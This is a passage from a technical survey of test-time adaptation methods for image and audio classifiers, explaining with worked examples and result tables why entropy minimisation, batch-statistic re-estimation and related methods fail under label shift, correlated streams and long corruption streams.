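TTAB, the benchmark that uses true labels to choose settings, includes a test on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs in which only the class proportions change. Zhao and colleagues drew the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate them at random. A low value of its parameter α makes the proportions more uneven and produces batches dominated by very few classes. The table gives error rates in percent.

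| Method | α = 0.01 (most uneven) | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 7.8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 77.8 | 64.5 | 18.2 |
| TENT, online | 76.3 | 62.2 | 16.2 |
| SHOT, episodic | 10.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| SHOT, online | 39.1 | 30.0 | 10.7 |
| MEMO, episodic | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

At the most extreme setting, re-estimation raised the network's error from below 10% to above 75%. TENT's error was nearly the same, so its entropy training had little further effect. Even at α = 1, re-estimation almost tripled the error. On CIFAR-100 at the same α, it raised the error from 31.2% to 41.9%.

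Unbalanced classes could also explain some of the harm that re-estimation did on the bird recordings, although the bird study can't confirm this.

Using the true labels to choose the number of update steps helped MEMO reach its error of 0.1%, but it doesn't fully explain the result. The other episodic methods had the same help, and episodic TENT still had an error of 76.8%.

The mix of classes in each batch probably matters more. MEMO was designed for single images, but TTAB combines its updates for all the images in a batch. If almost every image shows the same class, an update that pushes all predictions towards the most common one will make nearly all of them correct. TENT can't benefit in the same way, because replacing the statistics has already made its predictions unreliable.

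Zhao and colleagues don't explain the result, but their other figures fit this account. MEMO's error rises as the batches become more mixed. On CIFAR-10-C, the error was 38.1% in the ordinary test but 12.7% when neighbouring images tended to share a class. If MEMO had handled each image separately, the order would have made no difference. The 0.1% is therefore weak evidence of how MEMO would perform on mixed batches, or without labels to determine when to stop.

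### The cost of forcing balanced predictions

SHOT did not re-estimate the statistics in these tests, so its 39.1% error must come from training. The likely cause is its balance term, which rewards the model for predicting all classes equally often.

Suppose 90% of the target images show cats and 10% show dogs, and the balance term succeeds in making half of the model's confident predictions "dog". Even if these include every real dog, the other 40% of the images must be cats labelled as dogs. At least 40% of the predictions are therefore wrong. In general, if π_k is the true share of class k and q_k is its share of the predictions,

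minimum error = ½ Σ_k |q_k − π_k|

SHOT's loss can favour such errors. For fully confident predictions, its first two terms add up to −0.33 if every image gets the right label, and to −0.69 if the predictions are split equally between the classes. Minimising these terms therefore favours the equal split, which mislabels some images. Correct pseudo-labels can counteract this, but SHOT computes them from the same changing predictions.

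The balance term can also help when the source data are unbalanced but the target data are balanced. Zhao and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on unbalanced data and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. When the target had the same uneven proportions, TENT reduced the error from 12.6% to 7.0%. When the target was balanced, TENT raised the error from 76.1% to 80.1%, but SHOT reduced it to 67.4%. TENT's performance therefore depends on whether the proportions have changed since training, and even a change to balanced proportions can be harmful.

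### When neighbouring examples share a class

Even if all classes are equally common over a day, a camera may record them in long runs. For example, most objects on a motorway are cars, while pedestrians and bicycles appear later in town. In such a class-correlated stream, each batch has its own label shift, and online adaptation carries the effects into later batches.

*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the lead author of the bird study, illustrates how entropy minimisation can fail when early batches contain only one class. Suppose a boundary separates a cluster of red points from a cluster of green points, and the first two batches contain only red points. Entropy minimisation moves the boundary away from the red points because this makes the model more confident, and there are no green points to counteract the shift.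 By the time green points arrive in the third batch, the boundary has moved past their cluster, so the model labels them red.

Without labels, the failure can be hard to notice from entropy curves. Boudiaf and colleagues grouped images by class and ran the method at three learning rates. Entropy fell during adaptation, as intended, but accuracy collapsed at two of the three rates.

*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of order by testing methods on the same corrupted images, both shuffled and class-correlated. It also used three naturally ordered streams: KITTI (driving scenes, with rain added to the target images), HARTH (readings from body-worn movement sensors) and ExtraSensory (phone sensor data from people's everyday activities). The table gives error rates in percent for batches of 64. LAME and NOTE are methods designed for correlated streams.

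| Target stream | Direct transfer | Re-estimated statistics | TENT | LAME | NOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | 42.3 | 21.6 | 18.8 | 44.1 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, correlated | 42.3 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 36.2 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 86.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet-C, correlated | 86.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 82.7 | 80.6 |
| KITTI | 12.3 | 35.4 | 39.6 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| HARTH | 62.6 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 61.0 | 51.0 |
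| ExtraSensory | 50.2 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 50.7 | 45.4 |

On CIFAR-10-C, changing only the order of the test examples turned TENT's gain of 23.5 points into a loss of 34.1. Re-estimation and TENT also hurt performance on all three natural streams. Larger batches reduced the damage on CIFAR-10-C because they are more likely to mix classes, but they make the user wait longer for predictions.

### Reweighting predictions for the new proportions

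If only the class proportions have changed, there is no need to alter the network. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives medical screening and fraud detection as typical cases of label shift. Write p_s for source probabilities and p_t for target probabilities. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) p(y) in each domain. Since label shift leaves p(x|y) the same in both, dividing one expression by the other gives

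p_t(y|x) ∝ p_s(y|x) · p_t(y) / p_s(y)

Correcting for changed class proportions means multiplying each of the source model's probabilities, p_s(y|x), by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

In the earlier flu example, a patient with a fever had flu with probability 0.31 when 10% of patients had flu. If that share rises to 50%, the value for flu becomes 0.31 · 0.5/0.1 = 1.55, and the value for a cold becomes 0.69 · 0.5/0.9 = 0.38. Dividing the flu value by the sum of the two gives a flu probability of 0.80, which matches the direct calculation. In the example of Burns and Steinhardt, the same formula would move the boundary to 0.49.

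The target class proportions p_t(y) are unknown, but one way to estimate them is from the model's error rates on labelled source data. Suppose the model labels 90% of cats and 20% of dogs "cat". If a fraction π of the target images are cats and the rest are dogs, the model should label a fraction 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) of them "cat". If it labels 76% of them "cat", solving for π gives 0.8. Someone without the source data would need the original developer to supply these error rates.

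This estimate fails if the images have changed too. Suppose the target photographs are blurred, and the model recognises only 70% of cats but still labels 20% of dogs "cat". If 80% of the images are cats, it labels 60% of them "cat", and the calculation gives π = 0.57 instead of 0.8. Reweighting with that figure shifts the predictions too little towards cats. The formula also requires accurate probabilities from the source model, but models are often overconfident on shifted data.

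According to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026), methods for correcting label shift without target labels usually need a batch of target data and do not handle class proportions that keep changing.

Correcting only for the source proportions still requires a guess about the target. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested this with a network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which five classes had only a tenth of their usual images. Dividing the predictions by the source proportions worked better than assuming that all classes had been equally common in training when the target was roughly balanced. It worked worse when the target kept the source imbalance, because it penalised the common classes unnecessarily.

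### LAME: changing the answers and leaving the network alone

Boudiaf and colleagues designed LAME (Laplacian adjusted maximum-likelihood estimation) to avoid the drifting boundary. It never updates the network, so a bad batch can't affect later ones. Within each batch, LAME looks for answers that stay close to the model's predictions but agree for images with similar features. It starts from the model's probability q_ik that image i belongs to class k and repeats the update

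z_ik ∝ q_ik · exp( Σ_j w_ij z_jk )

until the answers z stop changing. The weight w_ij is larger when images i and j have more similar features.

Suppose a batch contains three frames from a video of a dog, and the model gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with the remaining probability in each frame going to "cat". With all weights between different frames set to 1, the third frame's value for "dog" is 0.4 · exp(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 2.19, and its value for "cat" is 0.6 · exp(0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.81. Scaling these values to sum to 1 gives "dog" a probability of 0.73, so one update corrects the prediction. NOTELA's neighbour term works similarly, but NOTELA then trains the network on the result.

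LAME doesn't require balanced predictions, a constraint that Boudiaf and colleagues consider irrelevant or even harmful here. They selected one group of settings for each method across 12 validation scenarios, using a single ResNet-50, and kept these settings for all later tests. Four of the seven test scenarios had shuffled images, two of them with unbalanced classes. The other three had correlated images, and two of those were based on video. The table gives average accuracy in percent. This version of SHOT has the entropy and balance terms but no pseudo-labels.

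| Source model | Direct transfer | Re-estimated statistics | TENT | SHOT | LAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for tuning | 52.1 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| ResNet-50 from another developer | 53.4 | 50.4 | 28.5 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 67.7 | – | 54.0 | 65.3 | 71.2 |

Most of LAME's benefit came from the correlated scenarios, where it gained 6.7 points on average. On shuffled, balanced data it gained nothing and sometimes lost about half a point. Gong and colleagues found a larger loss of 1.8 points on shuffled CIFAR-10-C. LAME misses the large gains that updating the network brings on such data, but it loses little when conditions don't suit it.

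### NOTE: a balanced memory and per-image normalisation

Gong and colleagues kept TENT's entropy training but changed the data it uses. NOTE stores 64 images sampled from the whole stream so far and updates the network from this memory instead of from the latest batch. When the memory is full, it handles each new image as follows:

1. If the image's predicted class is not among the most common in the memory, it replaces a random image from one of the most common classes.
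2. Otherwise it may replace a random image of its own predicted class. The probability is the number of images of that class in the memory divided by the number seen so far.

The first rule keeps the classes in the memory balanced, and the second stops the latest run of images from replacing all the earlier ones. The memory relies on predicted labels, so systematic errors in those labels can still unbalance it.

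NOTE also replaces batch normalisation with a layer that corrects the statistics for one image at a time. The layer uses the source mean unless the image's own mean differs from it by more than chance would likely explain, in which case it shifts the source mean towards the image's mean by only the excess. Suppose a channel has a source mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and each image has 64 positions. The standard error of an image's mean is 2/√64 = 0.25, and NOTE sets the threshold at four standard errors, or 1.0. An image with a mean of 4.5 is within the threshold, so the layer uses the source mean of 5. An image with a mean of 3 is 2.0 away, which exceeds the threshold by 1.0, so the layer uses 4. NOTE corrects the variance in the same way.

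The developer has to build this layer into the network during source training, so NOTE starts from a different source model than the other methods. Part of its advantage exists before any training on target data. With the new layer alone, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 24.6% in either order, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary network. Adding the memory reduced the error to 21.1% on the correlated stream.

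The memory also works on an ordinary batch-normalised network, cutting the error on the correlated stream from 42.3% to 27.5%. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this in TTAB, where NOTE with ordinary batch normalisation reduced the error on correlated CIFAR-10-C from 44.3% to 25.7%. On the clean, unbalanced images at α = 0.01, the error was 9.0% with online NOTE and 7.8% with direct transfer. Repeated runs varied by more than two percentage points, so this difference may be due to chance.

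Even when a memory is balanced across classes, a video can fill each class's share with almost identical frames. *GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) therefore also rejects new images that are too similar to stored ones of the same predicted class. In its experiments, this helped most with small memories and correlated streams.

### Networks without batch statistics

Group and layer normalisation compute statistics from each image separately, so an unbalanced batch can't distort them. But a representative batch contains information about the shift that a single image does not, and these methods can't use it. When Burns and Steinhardt trained the same network with different types of normalisation, the batch-normalised version was the least accurate on CIFAR-10-C without adaptation but the most accurate with AdaBN.

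These layers also don't protect a model from its own training signal. In the LAME study, TENT lowered the average accuracy of ViT-B/16 by almost 14 points, although that network has no batch normalisation. The settings came from a different network, which may account for some of the drop.

More cautious corrections can leave such a model's accuracy almost unchanged under label shift. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) tests its method, TALOR, on clean ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer of the same kind. Even when the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point from about 85%. This shows that TALOR does little harm when there is nothing to correct, but the streams were probably easier than TTAB's, in which very few classes dominate each batch.

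### Balancing over a longer window

A balance term does less damage if it is weak and applies to many batches together. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) proposes SCALAR, an addition to existing methods. For ImageNet-C, SCALAR keeps the model's last 1,024 predictions and rescales them so that the total for each class approaches a chosen target, by default the same for every class. It then uses the rescaled predictions as soft pseudo-labels for the newest batch, alongside the original training loss.

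The test of SCALAR used an ImageNet-C stream in which about 84% of the images came from 50 of the 1,000 classes, and a different 50 dominated under each corruption. The table gives error rates in percent at three speeds of adaptation.

| Version of the method | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SCALAR | 86.8 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| SCALAR, equal class shares | 48.1 | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| SCALAR, true class shares | 46.1 | 42.5 | 48.2 |

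Without SCALAR, fast adaptation collapsed in two of three runs. SCALAR with equal class shares prevented this, even though those shares were far from the stream's true ones, and using the true shares worked only slightly better. When adaptation was slow and already stable, equal shares raised the error slightly, by 1.6 points. The first row shows the same adaptation method without SCALAR, so these figures don't show whether the adapted model beat the unchanged one on this stream.

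Other methods use the imbalance. If most of a batch belongs to one class, an ambiguous image probably does too. Huang and colleagues tested methods for CLIP on increasingly correlated streams. Most stayed close to zero-shot accuracy and got slightly worse as the correlation grew, but StatA and MOON, which label a whole batch jointly, improved. In the most extreme stream, where the classes arrived separately, StatA reached 53.5% and MOON 71.0%.

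### Batches that mix several shifts

An online service may receive photographs from many cameras, so one batch can contain dark, blurred and clear images. If half the images in a batch have a channel mean of 3, the other half have a mean of 7, and the source mean is 5, the batch mean is also 5. Re-estimating the mean therefore leaves it unchanged, although both halves need correcting. The estimated variance rises because the two halves have different means, but rescaling every activation by the same factor can't make those means equal.

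Mixed batches cause a similar problem when parameters are updated. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran TENT separately on each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and compared the directions in which the parameters moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 would mean identical directions, and the direction for one corruption was almost unrelated to those for some of the others. A single update for a batch that mixes corruptions has to compromise between these directions.

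Their method, MoETTA, keeps several sets of normalisation parameters and learns which set to use for each image. The table shows accuracy in percent on mixed batches. The broader mixture adds artistic renditions, sketches and photographs chosen to be difficult to ImageNet-C. BECoTTA, an earlier method, also divides its updates among several sets of parameters. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

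| Source model and data | Direct transfer | TENT | BECoTTA | MoETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, mixed corruptions | 55.5 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| ViT-B/16, broader mixture | 54.2 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 65.1 |
| ConvNeXt, mixed corruptions | 54.8 | 58.9 | 50.2 | 67.4 |
| ConvNeXt, broader mixture | 53.9 | 58.2 | 28.3 | 65.7 |

Mixing the shifts did not make TENT harmful on these two networks, neither of which uses batch normalisation. But BECoTTA was less accurate than direct transfer on ConvNeXt, and its results varied widely between runs. MoETTA had the best accuracy throughout, but it depends on a loss term that spreads the images across the sets of parameters. When Fan and colleagues removed that term, accuracy on the mixed corruptions dropped to 26.3%, less than half that of the unchanged transformer.

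## Entropy minimisation: why it helps at first and can then fail

On unbalanced batches, the re-estimated statistics caused most of TENT's harm. But TENT also did harm on two networks with group normalisation, where only the entropy training could be to blame. The usual argument for that training has three premises:

1. Confident predictions are more often right than uncertain ones.
2. The boundaries between classes run through sparse regions (the cluster assumption).
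3. Raising the model's confidence moves its boundaries out of dense regions, and therefore to better places.

Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions are more often correct, which supports the first premise. They also found that heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the model's loss. But these results describe a model that isn't changing, so they don't show that making a particular prediction more confident makes it more likely to be right.

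### What one update does to a prediction

The effect of entropy minimisation on a single prediction follows from the softmax formula. If the score a_k of class k rises slightly, the probability of class i changes at the rate

∂p_i/∂a_k = p_i (δ_ik − p_k)

where δ_ik is 1 if i and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the entropy H = −Σᵢ p_i log p_i and substituting this rate gives

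∂H/∂a_k = −Σᵢ (log p_i + 1) p_i (δ_ik − p_k) = −p_k (log p_k + H)

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient from each score, so a negative gradient raises the score. For example, a prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.90. The last column shows what its probabilities would be after one step with a learning rate of 1 if the scores could move freely.

| Class | Probability | log p_k + H | Gradient | Probability after one step |
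|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.39 | −0.23 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.31 | +0.09 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10 | −1.40 | +0.14 | 0.08 |

In this example, only the top class's score rises. In general, a class's score rises if its probability is above e^(−H), which is about 0.41 here. The scores of two nearly tied classes can both rise, as with probabilities of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, but the leader's rises more.

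The formula does not include the correct label. If the photograph shows class B, the step makes the right answer less likely, and so does the next. The gradient shrinks as the model approaches certainty. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the top class has a gradient of only −0.09. A confident mistake therefore gets little further reinforcement, but its own gradient never corrects it.

In a real network, an image's scores can't change independently of other images' scores, because all images share the parameters that TENT changes. An update that makes predictions more confident on most images can change which class scores highest for another. TENT corrects mistakes this way, but it can also introduce new ones.

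### How a boundary can settle in a gap or run past it

A toy example shows when shared parameters lead to a good boundary. Suppose two equally common classes form tight clusters along one feature x. The model computes z = x − b and gives the right-hand class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so its boundary lies at b. Adaptation can change only b. The table gives the average entropy for different boundary positions.

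| Positions of the clusters | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

When the clusters are far apart, the middle of the gap is a local minimum of entropy. A boundary that starts at 1 moves back to 0, as the argument for entropy minimisation predicts. When the clusters are closer together, the middle is a local maximum, and any small displacement grows until the boundary has passed one of the clusters and the model gives every example the same label. Entropy minimisation therefore needs both a sparse region between the classes and a model that starts with fairly confident predictions on both sides of it.

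In both rows, the entropy approaches zero as the boundary moves far away. The same is true with any number of classes. If the model outputs (1, 0, …, 0) for every input, each prediction has entropy −1 · log 1 = 0, counting 0 · log 0 as zero. Entropy can't be negative, so this constant output minimises the loss. Averaging over a batch doesn't rule it out, because changing a shift parameter β moves a channel by the same amount for every image.

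### When several labels can apply

A multi-label classifier, such as the one for bird recordings, computes a separate probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) for each class from its score z. The entropy of one such output is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

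∂H/∂z = −z p(1 − p)

Below a probability of 0.5, the score z is negative and the gradient is positive, so descent lowers the score. Suppose a clip contains a wren and a robin, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Both probabilities fall, whereas with a softmax at least one class would have to gain. The wren has a score of −0.41 and a gradient of +0.10, so one step with a learning rate of 1 reduces its probability from 0.40 to 0.38. Repeated steps push both probabilities towards zero, and a model that is certain there are no birds in any clip has zero entropy.

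This fits Boudiaf and colleagues' explanation of TENT's failure on the bird recordings, where the source model was much less confident than on its training data. Many birds that were present probably started with probabilities below 0.5. But lower probabilities reduce mean average precision only if the ranking of the species changes, and it wouldn't change if every score in a clip moved separately by a small step. The changes to shared parameters that lowered all the scores probably also removed information about which bird was singing.

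The multi-label gradient also can't be the only cause, because TENT still failed at four of the six sites with the overlapping birds removed and a softmax in use.

### Removing the images that the model gets right

If entropy minimisation works because confident predictions are mostly right, it should work much less well without the images the model classifies correctly. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested this on ImageNet photographs with a medium level of added noise. They adapted the model with TENT on some of the images and measured accuracy on the rest. In further runs, they first removed every adaptation image that the model already classified correctly, or every one whose true class was among its top ten guesses.

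| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in accuracy on the held-out images (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 |
| True class ranked first | 10.50 |
| True class among the top ten | 7.88 |

The correctly classified images made up 45% of the set and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for all the images. Confidence and accuracy therefore went together, as the first premise requires. But TENT kept about 85% of its gain when every prediction it started from was wrong. This undermines the first premise as an explanation, because the method doesn't depend on having correct predictions among its training examples. Removing images by their initial entropy, instead of by whether the model classified them correctly, led to similar results.

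The model misclassified the remaining images at the start, but it may have begun to classify some of them correctly as the shared parameters changed, and those images may then have supported further improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can keep learning from images it continues to misclassify.

### Two phases of adaptation

To find out what else could explain the gain, Press and colleagues tracked the network's features (embeddings) over 50,000 steps of TENT. They used a 50-layer network, three datasets of corrupted images and 16 broad classes. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and how long it rose varied with the data.

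They grouped the features into 16 clusters and measured how well separated these were with the silhouette score. For one image, this score is

s = (d_other − d_own) / max(d_own, d_other)

where d_own is the average distance to images in the same cluster and d_other is the average distance to images in the nearest other cluster. If these distances are 2 and 5, the score is 0.6. A second measure, the shift distance, matched each cluster with the average features of one class of clean ImageNet images and computed the average distance between the matched pairs.

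In more than 98% of cases, the clusters became better separated in both phases. During the first phase, they stayed close to the clean class averages, and the datasets whose separation improved most tended to gain the most accuracy (correlation 0.70). In the second phase, the clusters moved away from those averages, and larger shifts went with larger losses of accuracy (correlation −0.79).

These results support part of the second premise, since entropy minimisation creates tighter groups with clearer gaps. They contradict the third, because confidence and separation can keep improving while accuracy falls. Like SHOT, TENT leaves the final classifier unchanged, so it can assign the wrong label with high confidence to a tight cluster in the wrong place.

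The correlations come from comparing datasets, so they don't prove that the drift causes the loss. The clusters also may not match the true classes. Someone adapting a model usually can't measure the drift, because that requires the source data. Press and colleagues instead count how often predictions change to estimate accuracy without labels.

### Streams of millions of images

Most tests on ImageNet-C restart from the source model for each corruption, so they can end before the second phase begins. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a much longer test, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as an earlier test that joined the 15 most severe ImageNet-C corruptions into one stream.

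CCC applies two corruptions to each image, and one gradually weakens as the other strengthens, so fog might give way to snow. Corruptions differ greatly in difficulty, which could make a model appear to improve or collapse when only the images had changed. CCC therefore uses sequences that keep an unadapted 50-layer network's accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%. These were chosen by measuring the network's accuracy on every combination of corruptions, using more than 463 million corrupted images in total. With three speeds of change and three random orders for each level of difficulty, there are 27 runs.

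The table gives average accuracy in percent over the whole stream. ETA is EATA without its limit on parameter changes. RDumb is ETA with a full reset to the source model every 1,000 steps.

| Method | Earlier, shorter stream | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
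| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On CCC's easy split, TENT lost almost nine tenths of the unadapted model's accuracy. Re-estimating the statistics without any training gained 8.5 points on the same images, so TENT's collapse must have come from the entropy training, not the statistics. This is the reverse of the result on unbalanced batches. CCC suits re-estimation because it draws its images at random from all the classes and corrupts them with software.

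Methods that look safe on a short stream can fail on a longer one. CoTTA and ETA were both far more accurate than the unadapted model on the shorter stream. On the longer CCC stream, CoTTA was less accurate than the unadapted model at every difficulty, and ETA was less accurate at medium and hard. Adaptation could still help when starting accuracy was low. On the hard split, RDumb reached 9.6% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for the unadapted model, although most of that gain came from re-estimation.

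### A small model that rises and then collapses

Press and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a model with two input channels, one batch-normalisation layer and one linear layer. The data are two classes of points, separated along one direction. The corruption rotates the points slightly and adds noise, mostly nearly perpendicular to that direction. TENT can change only the scales of the two channels.

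With moderate noise, accuracy rises and then levels off. With much stronger noise, it also rises at first, but TENT continues past the good solution. The stronger noise spreads the points widely along the noise direction, so a boundary that splits them along that direction is far from most of them. The predictions become confident, but they depend on the noise and carry little information about the class. Entropy minimisation favours any direction in which the points are widely spread, whether or not it separates the classes.

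In this model, the scale parameters keep growing during adaptation. Larger scales stretch the scores, which lowers entropy even if no prediction changes. *The Entropy Enigma*, by Press and colleagues, describes an older experiment on two crescent-shaped classes in which entropy minimisation failed in the same way. The paper notes that freezing the last layer, as most test-time methods do, normally prevents this growth in the scores.

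The RDumb study looked for parameter growth in a real network running ETA on CCC. The parameters did grow, but the growth became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning.

### EATA: skipping examples and anchoring the parameters

EATA changes TENT in two ways. It first gives each image a weight in the loss:

w = exp(H₀ − H) if H < H₀ and |cos(p, p̄)| < 0.05, and w = 0 otherwise

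Here p̄ is the average of the model's earlier predictions, and cos measures how similar the new prediction is to it. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the threshold H₀ is 0.4 · log 1000, or about 2.76. A prediction with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8 if it differs enough from p̄, while one with an entropy of 3 gets a weight of zero. The similarity test is meant to stop the model from training repeatedly on similar predictions.

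EATA then adds a penalty for moving parameters away from their source values:

loss = average of wH + λ Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ_j⁰)²

The factor F_j is larger for parameters that have more influence on the predictions, and λ sets the overall strength of the anchor.

EATA adds the anchor to ETA, so comparing their CCC results shows the anchor's effect. On the medium split, ETA's accuracy was 1.1% and EATA's was 35.4%. Filtering out uncertain and repetitive examples alone did not prevent collapse. The anchor also slowed useful adaptation, which may be why EATA scored two points lower than ETA on the shorter stream.

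The anchor did not protect every network. On the medium split, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 scored 42.0% unadapted and 38.5% with EATA. Doubling λ lowered the score further, to 16.5%, so the problem wasn't that λ was too small. EATA's published code calculates F from clean ImageNet images, which a test-time method shouldn't have, so Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead. That change may have made the anchor less effective.

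Tuning λ on other corruptions didn't solve the problem either. For the 50-layer network, a λ of 100 did better than the usual 2,000 on the four corruptions kept aside for tuning, but it reduced EATA's accuracy on the hard split of CCC from 8.7% to 3.8%.

### SAR: flat minima and a recovery rule

SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation) also skips uncertain examples, but changes how the update works. Some parameter settings have low entropy while their close neighbours have much higher entropy. SAR tries to avoid these narrow minima on the assumption that a noisy update can easily push a model out of them. It takes each step in two stages:

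1. Move a short distance ρ from the current parameters θ in the direction that raises the loss L fastest: θ′ = θ + ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Compute the gradient at θ′, but apply it to the original parameters: θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ′).

The update therefore lowers the entropy both at a single point and in the region around it. SAR also keeps a running average of the entropy. If the average falls below a small threshold, SAR treats this as a sign of collapse and restores the source model.

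A flat minimum can still be wrong, because giving the same answer to every input produces almost zero entropy over a wide range of parameters. This is why SAR also needs the recovery rule. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026), SAR scored 22.3% on CCC with batches of 64 images, compared with 1.2% for TENT and 16.8% for the unadapted model. SAR therefore avoided the collapse, but re-estimating the statistics alone scored 27.3%, so SAR's training appears to have removed some of the benefit on this stream.

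### Resetting on a schedule or when the data change

RDumb's regular resets work because most of the gain comes early. ETA's accuracy on each corruption used for tuning peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore makes predictions worse for a short period.

The reset interval matters little over a wide range. On the tuning corruptions, resetting every 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps gave 46.0%, 46.7% and 46.4%, but resetting every 125 steps gave 42.1% because the model had too little time to adapt.

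RDumb raised ViT-B/16 from 42.0% to 50.2% on the medium split, where EATA had done harm. But a reset can't help if the first few hundred steps are already harmful. On the hard split, a Swin transformer, another type of vision transformer, fell from 9.3% to 8.0% with RDumb.

A fixed schedule can also discard useful adaptation when nothing has changed. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, proposes resetting when the model's predictions change abruptly. One version tracks the average μ and standard deviation σ of recent entropy values and resets if

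|H − μ| / σ > 2.5

If the average were 2.0 and the standard deviation 0.2, an entropy of 2.6 would trigger a reset. Another version compares the predicted probabilities with recent ones. Mishra tested each signal with a full reset and with a partial one that moves the parameters only partway back. The table gives accuracy in percent on the medium split of CCC, using streams of one million images.

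| Method | Fast change | Medium change | Slow change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 15.8 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Entropy signal, full reset | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| Entropy signal, partial reset | 40.2 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| Probability signal, full reset | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 |
| Probability signal, partial reset | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 41.7 |

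The best version gained 2.6 points on average, mostly when the corruptions changed quickly. Partial resets added almost nothing. The paper reports a gain of 2% to 3% in one place and 3% to 5% in another, but only the smaller range matches the table. Mishra also appears to have chosen the threshold of 2.5 on the same streams. A threshold of 3 gave 42.8%, which would reduce the gain to 1.2 points.

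The signal detects sudden changes in predictions, which may be harmless. It can also miss a slow drift towards a constant answer, because the running average drifts with the model and the difference may never be large enough to trigger a reset.

### Teachers that average and teachers that stay fixed

Instead of minimising entropy directly, CoTTA and several later methods train a student on a teacher's predictions, usually with differently altered copies of each image. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

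θ_teacher ← β θ_teacher + (1 − β) θ_student

The usual β is 0.999. CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values at every step. The averaging is meant to smooth out the student's errors. But the source model's direct share of the teacher after n steps is βⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. As the student's errors build up in the teacher, the teacher's labels get worse, and the student then trains on those labels.

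Sójka and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, setting β to 1 so that the teacher's learned parameters never change. They used two training losses and no other safeguards. The consistency loss makes the student's predictions match the teacher's. The contrastive loss makes the features of two altered copies of an image similar to each other and different from those of other images. Results are accuracy in percent.

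| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C once | ImageNet-C repeated 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, fixed teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, fixed teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

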